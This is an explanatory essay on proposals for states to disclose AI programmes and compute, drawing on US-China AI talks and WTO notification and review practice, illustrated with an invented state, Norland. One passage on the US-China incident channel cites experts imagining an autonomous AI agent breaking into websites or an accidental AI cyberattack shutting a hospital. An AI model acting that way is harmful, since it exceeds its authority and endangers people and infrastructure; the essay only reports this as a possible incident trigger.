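# Mandatory disclosure of state AI programmes and compute, with periodic review

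## What states would disclose, and what they disclose now

Mandatory disclosure of state AI programmes and compute is a proposed international rule that would require governments to tell one another, or an international body, what AI projects they have, how much computing power they hold and when they begin a large training run. Other states would review these reports at fixed intervals and could ask for explanations. As of December 2026, no government has such a duty. Detailed proposals exist, including a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. Governments also have decades of practice with similar duties in trade, arms control and public health.

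### Why computing power is the thing to report

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them or more. Training sets their values. A program has the model predict what comes next in a stretch of text, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over trillions of words, and in later stages it also rewards the model for solving problems correctly. After training, the developer can run the model, which uses its parameters to turn a user's question into an answer, produced piece by piece. A single answer takes little computation, but answering millions of people at once, or running thousands of AI agents around the clock, can occupy as many chips as training did.

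Both stages consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, but a large training run requires so many of these operations that a laptop would need millions of years to complete it. Specialised chips carry out thousands of them at once. The chips must constantly exchange results, so developers pack tens of thousands of them into data centres with fast cabling, heavy cooling and a large power supply.

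*Compute* is the usual word for this computing power, and there are two ways to measure it. One is to count the stock of chips. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. The other is to count the operations that the chips perform. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and an H100 manages at best about 10^15 of them a second. To get from chips to operations one multiplies:

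total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

If 30,000 H100s run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their top speed, they perform 30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or roughly 10^26, FLOP. A compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a duty applies, can be set as a number of chips owned or as a number of FLOP used in a training run.

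Reporting rules focus on compute because chips are easier to count and trace than ideas or code, which matter at least as much to what a model can do. A researcher can carry a new training method abroad in her head, and a finished model fits on a few hard drives and can be copied without a trace. Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, and sales leave invoices. With their servers and cooling, 30,000 H100s draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from the electricity company. An official can fill in a form about chips without being able to read code. But the form doesn't show how well developers used the chips, or for what, since the same data centre can train a model, run one or forecast the weather.

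### Four acts and three kinds of project

Norland, an invented state, has AI chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s. Of these, 150,000 are at a private company's site, 30,000 are at a defence ministry site, and Norland rents the remaining 20,000 in a data centre abroad.

People use "disclosure" for at least four things that Norland and its neighbours might do. Norland *notifies* when it reports that a specified event has happened, such as the company starting a training run above the threshold on 3 March. It *declares* when it gives its regular, full account, say every January, of its AI projects, its chips and what it used them for. Someone else *verifies* the declaration by checking that it is correct (the defence site really holds 30,000 chips) and complete (there is no undeclared site). Completeness is harder to check because inspectors can visit the sites Norland listed but have no list of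 those it left off. Other states or an international body *review* the declarations by examining them on a schedule, and Norland has to answer for what they find.

A regime can have some of these and lack the others. Norland might send every notification on time and never be questioned about any of them. Or its peers might hold a review every two years based on figures that nobody has checked. A review can also be empty in a stricter sense, if no possible finding would change what anyone does.

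A state AI programme is a project that a government runs itself, as Norland's defence ministry does at its own site, or one that it funds or directs but others carry out. Any other project under its jurisdiction is private work, even though the government can regulate it. The two can be hard to tell apart. If the ministry pays the company to train a model on 10,000 of the company's chips, one honest official might classify that as a state programme and another as private work. When honest officials apply the same rule and reach different answers, the rule is vague about notifiability, meaning which projects must be reported.

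Three quarters of Norland's chips are at the company's site, so a rule limited to state AI programmes could miss most of the country's training capacity. If the rule also covered private work, Norland would first need a domestic law requiring companies to give it the information.

The host country can see the building that holds the 20,000 rented chips, and Norland can see the rental contract. Unless the rule assigns the chips to one of them, both countries may report them, or neither may. Governments already treat rented compute as strategically important. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

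Robert Trager, a director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, saw the same gap and proposed an international reporting regime for both AI developers and compute providers. The initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) records his argument that a developer can avoid its own regulator by splitting one training run between providers in several countries, and that only pooled reports would reveal this. Trager granted that providers' customers would worry about confidentiality, and suggested reporting only metadata where possible. He also granted that national security might require exceptions. That is a large concession, because the first thing Norland would withhold under such an exception is its defence ministry's 30,000 chips.

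### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of early December 2026, no international arrangement, concluded or announced, obliges a state to disclose its compute or training runs. The most important arrangement is the understanding that the United States and China reached in September, because they are the two leading AI powers.

The two governments set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The White House added that the next exchange would take place by November 2026 and that the two sides would set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent*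 (2026), agrees on each point but keeps the term AI. China's commerce ministry added that the dialogue is part of the two countries' trade consultations, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the two men had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both are economic officials, and it is not obvious that their remit covers a defence ministry's stock of chips.

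The incident channel is the nearest thing here to a duty to notify, but most of its details are still missing. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents justify using the channel or what each side would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the trigger to be an autonomous AI agent that breaks into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said each government would first need a domestic system that makes its major AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a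 threshold for notifying each other.

Even an incident-reporting channel that worked perfectly would leave compute undisclosed, because states would report only when something went wrong. If Norland's company trained the most powerful model in the world and nothing went wrong, Norland would have nothing to report.

Bessent has described somewhat wider ambitions. Before the September summit, he spoke of a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). They could do this without disclosing which models they have or how those models scored.

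The analysis in War on the Rocks classes the whole arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to be more open with each other, without the enforcement or verification that arms control usually brings. Cold War rivals found such measures useful, including the 1963 hotline, but states can easily leave them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information on its armed forces as called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

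### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The official Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The readout contains nothing about military AI, compute or disclosure.

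The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached a more definite agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted. The agreement may well be sincere, but as it stands, another state could not hold either party to it. It also concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not make either country disclose any of its chips.

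Trump's position is unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, but also that the technology has "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". In the same week he said that he and Xi both want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These statements are consistent if he supports national rules and talks between two governments but rejects a global regulator. In that case, he would also oppose a binding duty to report to an international body.

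Beijing says it wants global rules on AI. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*). A year earlier, Xi had promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, while Washington was rejecting efforts to regulate AI in international bodies (Dawn, *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*). The two governments therefore disagree about the forum and have yet to reach the contents of any rules. It is also unclear whether China would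 disclose its own AI activity, since none of these statements includes an offer to report chips or training runs.

### Wider declarations

States are similarly cautious about military AI, where their own programmes are most directly at stake. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signatories are to share information on their national oversight arrangements "where consistent with national security", which leaves each government to decide what to share. The United States and China did not sign, although the declaration was non-binding, as reported in The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*.

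A French-led statement of November 2026 comes closer to disclosure. Its first signatories include Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. According to Global News, they undertook to share more information and to build "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". They will also work towards a public repository of non-sensitive information about AI risk assessments, in a standard format that allows comparison between models. The standard format improves on free-form promises, but the statement is about risks and incidents, and it is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but told Global News that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

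Britain wants to go further in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the country would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A reporting regime needs disclosure and independent checks, among other things, so the compact could become a way to establish one. For now it is only an intention, with no agreed text to hold governments to.

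### Reporting duties that already exist on paper

One treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires states to report on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. Each party must report to a conference of all the parties on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and private actors, first within two years of joining and then periodically.

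Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If Norland joined, the first two exclusions would cover the defence site, and the third would normally cover a training run at the company's site, since a model in training is not yet available for use. Norland's report might still describe how its welfare office uses AI to assess claims and what remedies are open to people the office treats unfairly.

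The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Once in force, it would give states practice in reporting on AI but would not require them to count chips.

The reporting scheme that has produced the most reports collects them from companies and other organisations, not from states. The G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and since February 2025 organisations have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they manage the risks of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, receives and publishes the answers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) studied the first round. The questionnaire has 39 questions under seven headings, from risk evaluation to the labelling of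 AI-generated content, but no heading for compute or training runs. Participation is voluntary. By late November 2025 there were 24 submissions, nine of them from Japan, seven from the United States and none from China.

Their findings are relevant to drafting a state's declaration. The scheme set no page limit or fixed format, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with material on particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Some were unsure whether to answer as a developer or a user of AI. Bogen and colleagues credit this freedom with attracting a wide range of participants, but found that it also made the reports hard to compare. The companies had little reason to hide their risk policies, since they were publishing them by choice, but a state required to report its military computing power would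 have more reason to use a loose format to conceal information.

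## How notification and review work, and fail, in the World Trade Organization

Trade officials have far more experience of compulsory reporting than AI officials do. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the Geneva body through which 166 members make and apply trade rules. *Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization* (Karlas and Parízek, 2019) counts around 170 different notifications in the WTO's system. Members agreed to these notification duties in binding treaties, and the WTO records who has met them. Most members are currently behind on their subsidy notifications.

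### What members must report

A subsidy can let a company undersell more efficient foreign rivals, and foreign governments often cannot see it. Article 25 of the WTO's subsidies agreement therefore requires each member to report its own subsidies. A reportable subsidy must involve a financial contribution by a government or public body. Such contributions include grants, loans and loan guarantees, according to the text reproduced in the Trade Compliance Center's *Multilateral Agreements On Trade In Goods*. The contribution must give the recipient a benefit, meaning better terms than the market offers. It must also be specific, meaning it goes to certain companies or industries rather than the whole economy.

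For each programme that fits, the official reports the form, amount, purpose and duration, with statistics that help other members judge the effect on trade. The treaty sets a deadline of 30 June each year, but members have settled on one full notification every two years. A government that thinks it has nothing to report must still file a "nil" notification (Valencia, 2024, *WTO members' notification obligations over time*). A committee of all members then examines the filings. Any member can ask in writing about a subsidy, or ask why a programme is missing. The other government must answer "as quickly as possible", but the treaty sets no deadline.

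Suppose Norland's state utility sells power at half price to the company with 150,000 chips. Two officials, both reading the agreement honestly, disagree about whether this is a specific subsidy. One says it is, because the state is supplying a good below the market price to a single company. Her colleague points out that the same tariff is open to any customer drawing more than 100 megawatts. She replies that no other customer in Norland draws that much.

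A different duty covers technical regulations, which are compulsory requirements for products, such as the design of a plug or the wording of a label. Under Article 2.9 of the WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government must notify a draft regulation if it departs from the relevant international standard (or no such standard exists) and "may have a significant effect on trade of other Members". The government must publish an early notice, tell other members through the WTO's Secretariat which products the rule would cover and why, supply the draft on request, and allow time for comments, which it must take into account. Neither the treaty nor later guidance from the committee in charge sets a figure for "significant", though the guidance lists factors to consider, such as the value of the imports and the difficulty foreign producers would have in complying.

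Under this duty, other governments hear of a technical regulation while it can still be changed, but they usually hear of a subsidy after payments have begun. Requiring Norland to notify a training run before it starts would resemble the rule for technical regulations, while a yearly declaration of its chips would be closer to the rule for subsidies.

The Trade Policy Review Mechanism covers a member's trade policy as a whole. The four largest traders, with the European Union counted as one, are reviewed every three years, the next sixteen every five and the rest every seven, with longer gaps possible for the poorest countries. These intervals were two, four and six years until members amended the treaty in 2017. The government under review writes one report and the Secretariat writes another, on its own responsibility. Other members send written questions, the government answers them, and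 everyone meets to discuss the results, which the WTO publishes.

Under the treaty, a review is also not meant to serve as a basis for enforcing specific obligations or settling disputes, and it can't impose new commitments. These limits presumably make governments more willing to answer questions, but a reviewer who finds a clear breach has to pursue it outside the review.

### How many members file

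By 30 October 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, 73 members had filed their 2025 subsidy notifications and 93 had not, according to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026). The committee's chair, Raimondas Alisauskas of Lithuania, pointed to a long decline in the filing rate, including nil notifications, from 77 per cent for the 1995 round to 44 per cent for 2025.

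That comparison probably overstates the decline, because members keep filing for years after a deadline and have had three decades to file for the 1995 round. A fairer comparison is with October 2016, also sixteen months after a deadline, when 89 of the WTO's then 164 members had yet to file for 2015 (Williams, 2016, *WTO Disappointed in Members Ignoring Requests to Report Their Subsidies*). About 46 per cent had therefore filed, so on this measure the rate has hardly changed in ten years. Williams also reported that 63 members had still not filed for 2013, more than three years after that deadline.

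Across the whole system, Karlas and Parízek found that between 1995 and 2014 some members met well over 80 per cent of their notification obligations and others less than 20 per cent. Their data cover one-time and regular obligations, for which anyone can work out how many filings were due. A compliance rate for technical regulations is much harder to calculate, because nobody has a list of all the draft rules that governments ought to have notified. Similarly, other states would notice if Norland's January declaration didn't arrive, but if Norland never notified a training run, they might not know that it had taken place.

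A member can also file on time and leave out most of its subsidies. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a think tank, tested this by compiling a "shadow" notification for Germany, described in *Blowing the whistle on poor subsidy notifications at the WTO*. For 2006, the WTO had received notice of 11 specific German subsidies worth €1.25 billion. Using what it considered a conservative approach, the institute found 180 that should have been notified, worth €10.8 billion, so about 88 per cent by value was missing. The institute had to make its own judgements about what counts, and a German official might dispute some of them, but probably not enough to close the gap. It chose Germany partly because the country publishes a great deal about its subsidies at home, so neither secrecy nor ignorance can be the main explanation for the omissions.

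Replies to questions are slow too. At a 2026 meeting of the agriculture committee, the chair noted that several replies were outstanding and urged members to answer, according to the WTO's *Members discuss agriculture domestic support, impact of El Nino*. In October 2026 the subsidies committee was still reviewing a Russian notification for 2019.

### Why governments do not file

Critics offer several explanations for the poor record, and they call for different remedies. It helps to write down the choice a government faces. It has reason to report a measure if

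r + q × s > c + p × l

Here r is what the government gains from reporting even if nobody forces it to, such as a reputation for openness or a stronger claim to see other countries' reports. q is the chance that others detect an omission, and s is the harm to the government if they do. The terms that weigh against reporting are c, the staff time it takes; p, the chance that the report leads to a legal challenge; and l, the damage from that challenge. Nobody can put reliable numbers on these terms, but each of the usual explanations is a claim about one or two of them.

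The lack-of-staff explanation concerns c, and good evidence supports it. Karlas and Parízek tested five explanations for why compliance differs between members and found support for four, stressing administrative capacity and membership of other international organisations. They also found a strong link between compliance and the size of a member's economy. A small trade ministry may have to collect figures from a dozen other ministries that have no reason to hurry.

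A lack of staff does not seem to be the whole problem. Germany has plenty of trade officials, and its notification was still mostly blank. Free help has also had limited uptake. The WTO runs a three-phase project to help officials from poorer members identify notifiable programmes and draft their reports, but only nine of the 33 members invited to the November 2026 round had said they would come, which disappointed the chair. The low response is weaker evidence, since a ministry with three trade officials may struggle to spare one for a workshop.

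Unclear definitions raise c, because officials must spend time working out what the rule covers. They also lower q, because an omission is hard to prove when the rule can be read in several ways. More than thirty years after the agreement was concluded, officials still need to practise applying its definitions. The agenda of the WTO (2026) workshop on subsidy notifications includes an exercise in which small groups try to identify the financial contribution, the benefit and the specificity in invented scenarios.

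Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a subsidy. The European Union had treated foreign entities' support for Indonesian steel as if the Indonesian government had given it. A WTO panel held that the agreement's list of financial contributions is closed and excludes cases where one government induces another to pay, according to Sentinel Assam's *Experts examine WTO verdict on cross border subsidies, flag policy challenges*. Experts who discussed the ruling in New Delhi in 2026 added that whether an entity is a "public body" depends on what it does and how it relates to the state, not on its formal label. These issues would arise in Norland if a foreign government paid for its data centre, or if a nominally private laboratory took its instructions from the defence ministry.

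The vagueness is worse because each government decides for itself whether its measure is notifiable, and no WTO office can give it a binding answer in advance. The Secretariat's *Technical Cooperation Handbook on Notification Requirements* (2022) offers guidance, but carries a disclaimer that it is not a legal interpretation of the duties it describes. A panel can interpret those duties authoritatively, but only after another member has brought a dispute. An official in doubt therefore has to choose between reporting too much and too little, and her minister is likely to prefer too little.

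One reason governments fail to notify subsidies is fear of litigation, which is a claim about p and l. A notification gives rivals a list of programmes to challenge, or to offset with extra import duties. The agreement provides that notifying a measure does not prejudge its legal status, so a report can't be treated as an admission of a breach, but rivals may still use the facts in it. It is hard to tell how much this fear matters. In December 2019 the WTO lost its working appeals body, which made it easier for a losing government to block a ruling. If fear of WTO litigation had been the main obstacle, one might expect governments to have filed more afterwards, but the rates for 2015 and 2025 show no such rise. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because governments can impose the extra duties without going to the WTO first.

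There is little disagreement that s, the penalty for being caught, is small. The Hinrich Foundation's *What happens when countries fail to notify new trade measures* explains that a member that fails to notify a measure faces no automatic penalty, and the measure stays in force. IISD lists the lack of effective sanctions among the possible reasons for under-reporting, along with the complexity of the procedure and uncertainty about what to report. When s is close to zero, detection hardly matters, and a government reports only if r alone outweighs the staff time and the legal risk. It may for a large exporter that wants to see other countries' records, but it often won't for a small, poor country with few subsidies and one overworked official, even if that country has nothing to hide.

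### What the reviews achieve

Defenders of the system think it should be judged by what members learn from one another, not by filing rates. They also think small states learn the most, because they lack the resources to study every trading partner themselves. *The Trade Policy Review Mechanism at 30* (2019) cites the December 2018 review of the United States. Thirty-nine countries and the European Union sent more than 1,700 questions, and another 27 countries made statements. More than half of the countries that made statements were low-income or lower-middle-income. The article also argues that the mechanism treats large and small members alike, whereas studies of international organisations often find that powerful states get special treatment.

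Participation in reviews is broad. *The Process Performance of the WTO Trade Policy Review Mechanism* (Karlas and Parízek, 2019) covers the reviews held in the WTO's first twenty years, from 1995 to 2014, and finds a very large rise in members' participation. In the most recent years covered, the participants in an average review accounted for up to 95 per cent of the reviewed country's imports. The paper also finds that reviews leave room for substantial criticism, especially of farm policy, but that the process is excessively formal, with little real discussion. Governments exchange written questions and answers, then read out prepared statements.

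Making a statement takes less work than writing forty questions, so the statements by poorer countries may not show much scrutiny. In *Peer-reviewing in the World Trade Organization*, Karlas and Parízek (2018) counted both statements and questions in all 95 reviews from 2009 to 2014. They found that the European Union and the United States were the most active, closely followed by China, Brazil and India. A small state can still benefit without asking anything, because it can read the answers larger members receive, but it would have much less to read if those members lost interest. Reviews are also less frequent than they used to be, and *Changing the TPRM* warns that the longer intervals, though they solve one problem, could harm developing countries.

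The committees that receive the notifications provide a stronger defence of the system. A member that objects to another's measure can raise a "trade concern" in the relevant committee without starting a legal dispute. The committee can't order a change and, as Japan's trade ministry, METI, points out, the decision stays with the governments concerned unless one of them goes to dispute settlement. Even so, of the 241 concerns raised in the Council for Trade in Goods between 1995 and May 2026, members have reported 46 as resolved and 39 as partially resolved, together 35 per cent, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

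The true share could well be higher, because the Secretariat now relies only on what the complaining member tells it, and the other 156 concerns include some on which that member has provided no information. But a government may have dropped a measure for its own reasons, and the figures don't separate those cases from those where the committee made a difference. Progress is slow in any single meeting. In November 2026 the technical barriers committee discussed 79 concerns and heard of positive developments in three earlier ones, including Indonesia's rules on halal products, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

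Still, settling or easing 85 trade disagreements is a real achievement for a process with no power to compel. Its success depends on conditions that trade meets. Exporters tell their governments when a foreign rule hurts them, so someone nearly always has a reason to read the notification and complain. A foreign company would feel the effect of Norland's tariffs within weeks but might never notice a training run at Norland's defence site.

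### When another member files the report

A government that finds a gap in another's report can fill it through *counter-notification*. For subsidies, Article 25 sets out two steps. The complaining member first raises the missing subsidy with the government concerned. If that government doesn't notify it promptly, the complaining member may itself bring the subsidy to the committee.

In October 2011, the United States counter-notified nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and about 50 Indian ones. This raised q in the inequality above to 1 for those programmes. American officials could identify them because authorities that grant subsidies usually have to publish rules on who qualifies, whereas governments publish no such rules for a secret data centre.

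Counter-notification works less well when the dispute is about how to count. In May 2018 the United States used a similar provision in the agriculture agreement against India, which buys wheat and rice from farmers at guaranteed prices. India's limit for such support was 10 per cent of the value of production. India's notifications reported support within the limit, but the United States calculated more than 60 per cent for wheat and more than 70 per cent for rice. Much of the difference arose because India counted only the grain the state had bought, while the United States counted all the grain eligible for the guaranteed price. India rejected the American method, and the agriculture committee had no power to choose between the two. India's farm support was still in dispute in 2026, when India told the committee that findings about its policies were based on disputed data sets.

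The same could easily happen with compute. Norland might declare the 120,000 chips that its company used last year, and a neighbour might counter-notify the 150,000 installed. Both figures could be correct, and other states would still not know whether Norland had broken the rule.

### Penalties for late filers

In November 2018 the United States, the European Union, Japan and others proposed penalties for late notification. A member that was more than a year late with a notification and had not asked for help would lose the chance to have its diplomats chair WTO bodies. It would also pay a supplement to its budget contribution, and other governments could ignore its questions in trade policy reviews. After a second year it would become an "inactive member" and speak after all the others in formal meetings. The proposal mattered enough to developing countries that their intergovernmental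 think tank, the South Centre, devoted a paper to it, *Notification and Transparency Issues in the WTO* (2019).

The sponsors revised their text in July 2019. According to IISD's *As WTO Talks Continue on Subsidy Reform Initiatives, Concerns Persist*, the revised text encouraged developing countries to ask the Secretariat for help and to tell the relevant bodies about their difficulties. The African Group, Cuba and India still objected, saying that many countries face severe shortages of capacity and that rich members also fall short on transparency. The German figures support the second point. A penalty for lateness would not have caught Germany's kind of failure, because a government can avoid the penalty by filing a thin report on time.

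The WTO normally decides by consensus, so a few determined opponents can block a change, and members have not adopted the penalties. Broader reform has also stalled. The General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, met for two days in October 2026 and reached no concrete decisions on reform (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). In November, members did agree to have the Secretariat publish a yearly analysis of filing rates and delays across 18 WTO bodies and 92 requirements. The analysis may embarrass some governments into filing, but it carries no other penalty.

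WTO members refused the proposed penalties even though none would have affected trade in goods. Adding penalties to an existing reporting duty requires the consent of the governments that would face them. The drafters of an AI regime would do better to settle the question of penalties before any government has overdue reports.

### A test for vague notifiability

Drafters can test whether a rule is vague before any state has to apply it. They write perhaps twenty short borderline cases about an invented country and ask ten officials from different governments, each working alone, to decide in each case whether the country must report. Since the country is invented, nobody gains from a particular answer.

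The drafters then count, for each case, how many pairs of officials agree. In one case, Norland's defence ministry pays the company to train a model on 10,000 of the company's chips, and the rule covers only state AI programmes. If seven officials say that Norland must report the project and three say that it need not, 24 of the 45 possible pairs agree, or 53 per cent. An even split would give 44 per cent and unanimity 100 per cent, so the rule produces barely more agreement on this case than no rule at all. The drafters can add a definition, such as that any project with more than half its funding from the state is a state programme, and repeat the test with new officials.

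The result also helps distinguish confusion from evasion. If nearly all the officials agree about the invented country, but their governments then omit the same kind of project from their own reports, clearer wording won't fix the omissions. If the officials disagree, penalties for omission would fall on honest governments as well as dishonest ones. The group exercises at the WTO's workshop are already close to this test. The WTO would only need to have participants answer separately first and keep the scores.

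### A test for empty review

To test a review, one can list its possible findings and write next to each who would act on it, what they would do, and by when. Only actions that would not have happened anyway count. A finding that everything is in order also counts if it would lead a neighbour to drop a precaution. If no finding would change what anyone does, the review has no practical effect.

Trade policy reviews can lead to further action, though not for every finding. If a review reveals an unreported subsidy, the review itself cannot be used to enforce anything, but a rival government can question the subsidy in committee, file a counter-notification or open its own investigation. If a review finds that a member is two years late with its notification, the chair may call the member's delegation and offer help, but nothing further happens if the delegation declines.

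For Norland, the list might include the finding that the defence ministry declared 30,000 chips at a site that draws 60 megawatts, enough for about 45,000. Suppose the rules let other states ask for an explanation but let Norland reply only that it has noted the question, and the next review is due in five years. The entry for that finding is then blank, however many questions the other states ask.

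## Why capabilities are harder to disclose than trade measures

Many WTO members file their subsidy reports late or not at all, although these reports seldom endanger anyone's security. A report on what Norland's defence ministry can do with its 30,000 chips might endanger security. A *capability* here means both what a state can do with its AI systems and its means of building more of them. Whether a government would ever file a report on its capabilities depends partly on how much they differ from tariffs or subsidies.

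### A tariff and a training run compared

A tariff works only if people know about it, because customs officers have to charge it and importers have to pay it. Article X:2 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the WTO inherited, forbids governments from enforcing a higher duty before officially publishing it, according to the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*. By the time Norland notifies the WTO of a new tariff, its importers have already read it. By contrast, an AI system that finds flaws in a neighbour's power grid works at least as well if the neighbour has never heard of it.

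The contrast is weaker for commercial AI. Norland's company advertises what its models can do because it wants customers. Some trade barriers are also secret, as when a minister privately tells customs officers to process a rival's fruit slowly.

Publicity also doesn't weaken a tariff. But if the neighbour learns that the ministry's system gets into its grid through one piece of control software, it can replace the software, and the system loses much of its value. A training method similarly gives less of an advantage once rivals copy it. The 30,000 chips, however, compute just as fast after Norland declares them. Norland therefore loses far less by reporting a count of chips than by describing its methods.

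A list of sites and dates could help a thief or a saboteur. A spy who knows that a 100-day training run began at the company's site on 3 March can expect a finished model to be there to steal around 11 June. Disclosing the location of the largest sites reveals little, because 150,000 H100s draw about 200 megawatts and a rival with satellites has probably already found the building. The defence site draws a fifth of that power, and its location may still be secret.

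Finally, a government can reverse a trade measure more easily than a disclosure. If Norland's labelling rule hurts foreign exporters, Norland can repeal it and trade resumes. If Norland discloses a training method and a rival then leaves the agreement, the rival keeps the method. Some information becomes outdated. If Norland doubles its number of chips every year, a rival relying on a three-year-old declaration has a figure that is an eighth of the true one. Methods probably become outdated more slowly than chip counts, which is another reason to ask for the counts first.

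### What trade law lets governments keep to themselves

Even the GATT, a treaty about commerce, exempts some sensitive information from disclosure. Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold any information if "it considers" that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The words "it considers" leave that judgement to the member that wants to withhold the information.

This exception, in Article XXI(a), is wider than the one in Article XXI(b), which lets a member take *action* to protect its security only in listed situations, such as the arms trade or an emergency in international relations. Article XXI(a) has no such list. Article 10.8.3 of the WTO agreement on technical regulations has a similar exception for information. The GATT's rules on state trading companies also let governments withhold information if disclosing it would harm "the legitimate commercial interests of particular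 enterprises" (text in the OAS's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*).

In an early test of the security exception, Czechoslovakia complained in 1949 that the United States was using export licences to keep ordinary goods from Eastern Europe. The Czechoslovak delegate said that Washington had stretched the term "war material" so far that nobody knew what it covered. The American delegate replied that the controls affected only 200 of 3,000 groups of goods. According to GATT's *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949), the British delegate thought the American action seemed justified, since each country had to have "the last resort" on its own security. The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Czechoslovakia announced that it didn't regard the decision as legally valid.

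The exception also keeps disputes from arising, because governments can hardly challenge measures they don't know about. In a 1983 memorandum, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *National Security Provisions of the GATT Treaty as Applied to Economic Embargoes* (1995), the US Commerce Department's general counsel, Sherman Unger, noted that there were few official interpretations of Article XXI. One reason, he wrote, was that its broad wording frees members from notifying security-related measures.

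Washington has since argued that WTO panels may not review security claims at all. In a submission on a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, quoted in Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, it called them "political matters not susceptible for review". The panel disagreed in 2019 and held that it could check whether one of the situations listed in Article XXI(b) existed. A panel would find such a check harder under Article XXI(a), because it has no such list and the evidence is the information the government is withholding.

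In trade, the exception removes only a small part of what members must report, because most tariffs and subsidies have no plausible link to defence. If negotiators copied the clause into an AI treaty, Norland could use it to avoid reporting anything about the defence site, and probably about any training run at the company's site that the ministry paid for.

### Subsidies are often secret too

Subsidies are trade measures, but they are not always public or easy to report. A subsidy can work when only the official who grants it and the company that receives it know the terms. Governments do leave subsidies out of their reports, and Germany's missing 88 per cent is an example.

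A subsidy can also lose value once rivals know of it. Suppose Norland's cheap electricity saves the company 20 million dollars a year on services it exports as part of a machine. A country that imports the machine can investigate the subsidy and charge an extra duty to offset it. So the usual contrast between public trade measures and secret capabilities is exaggerated, and some of the WTO's experience with reluctant governments applies to AI.

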